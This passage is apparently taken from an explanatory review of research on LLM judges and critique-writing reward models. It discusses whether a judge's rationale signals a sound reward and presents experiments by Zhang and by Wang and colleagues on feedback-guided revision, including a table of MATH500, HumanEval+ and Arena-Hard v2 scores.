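This means that neither accurate verdicts nor well-supported ones guarantee the better training reward. It doesn't refute the case for fidelity, because consistency with the verdict is a much weaker requirement than fidelity. In the pen problem, the advice to add the 5 is consistent with the verdict "incorrect" but misses the actual error.

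### A sign of a sound reward, or advice

During training, the rationale matters only as evidence of how the judge will treat answers it hasn't seen. A judge that rejects a solution because of a calculation error will probably reject other solutions with the same error, while one that rejects it for its tone may not. The rationale only has to show what the judge is responding to, so it needn't include a correction or be understandable to the generator.

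Advice has to meet those further requirements. Zhang and colleagues tested advice separately from training. A judge saw the criteria for a good answer and chose up to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight. It then wrote feedback without the criteria in view, and the policy revised its answer once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, and Qwen3-30B's feedback always helped more than gpt-oss-20b's. However, the feedback was guided by the same criteria used for grading, and the experiment had no control in which the policy revised its answers without feedback.

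Wang and colleagues also tested whether better reasons lead to more useful critiques. The critique-supervised reward model picked the best two answers from a small model, and each of the two reward models critiqued them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then combined the two answers into a new one, with instructions to make only the changes suggested in the critiques. The table compares the results with the small model's unedited answers.

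| Test | Small model's own answer | Edited with the verdict-only model's critiques | Edited with the critique-supervised model's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 62.9% | 67.0% | 68.4% |
| HumanEval+ | 77.1% | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 3.4% | 6.6% | 7.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that supervising the critiques made them more useful for revision. The design supports this, because the same model picked the answers in both cases and the same editor revised them, so only the critiques differed. Answers revised with the supervised critiques scored 4.9 points higher on HumanEval+, but only 1.4 points higher on MATH500 and less than half a point higher on Arena-Hard v2, and the paper gives no margins of error. Much of the gain over the small model's own answers may come from selection, since the critique-supervised model reached 67.6% on MATH500 and 86.0% on HumanEval+ just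 by picking the best of eight answers, without any editing.
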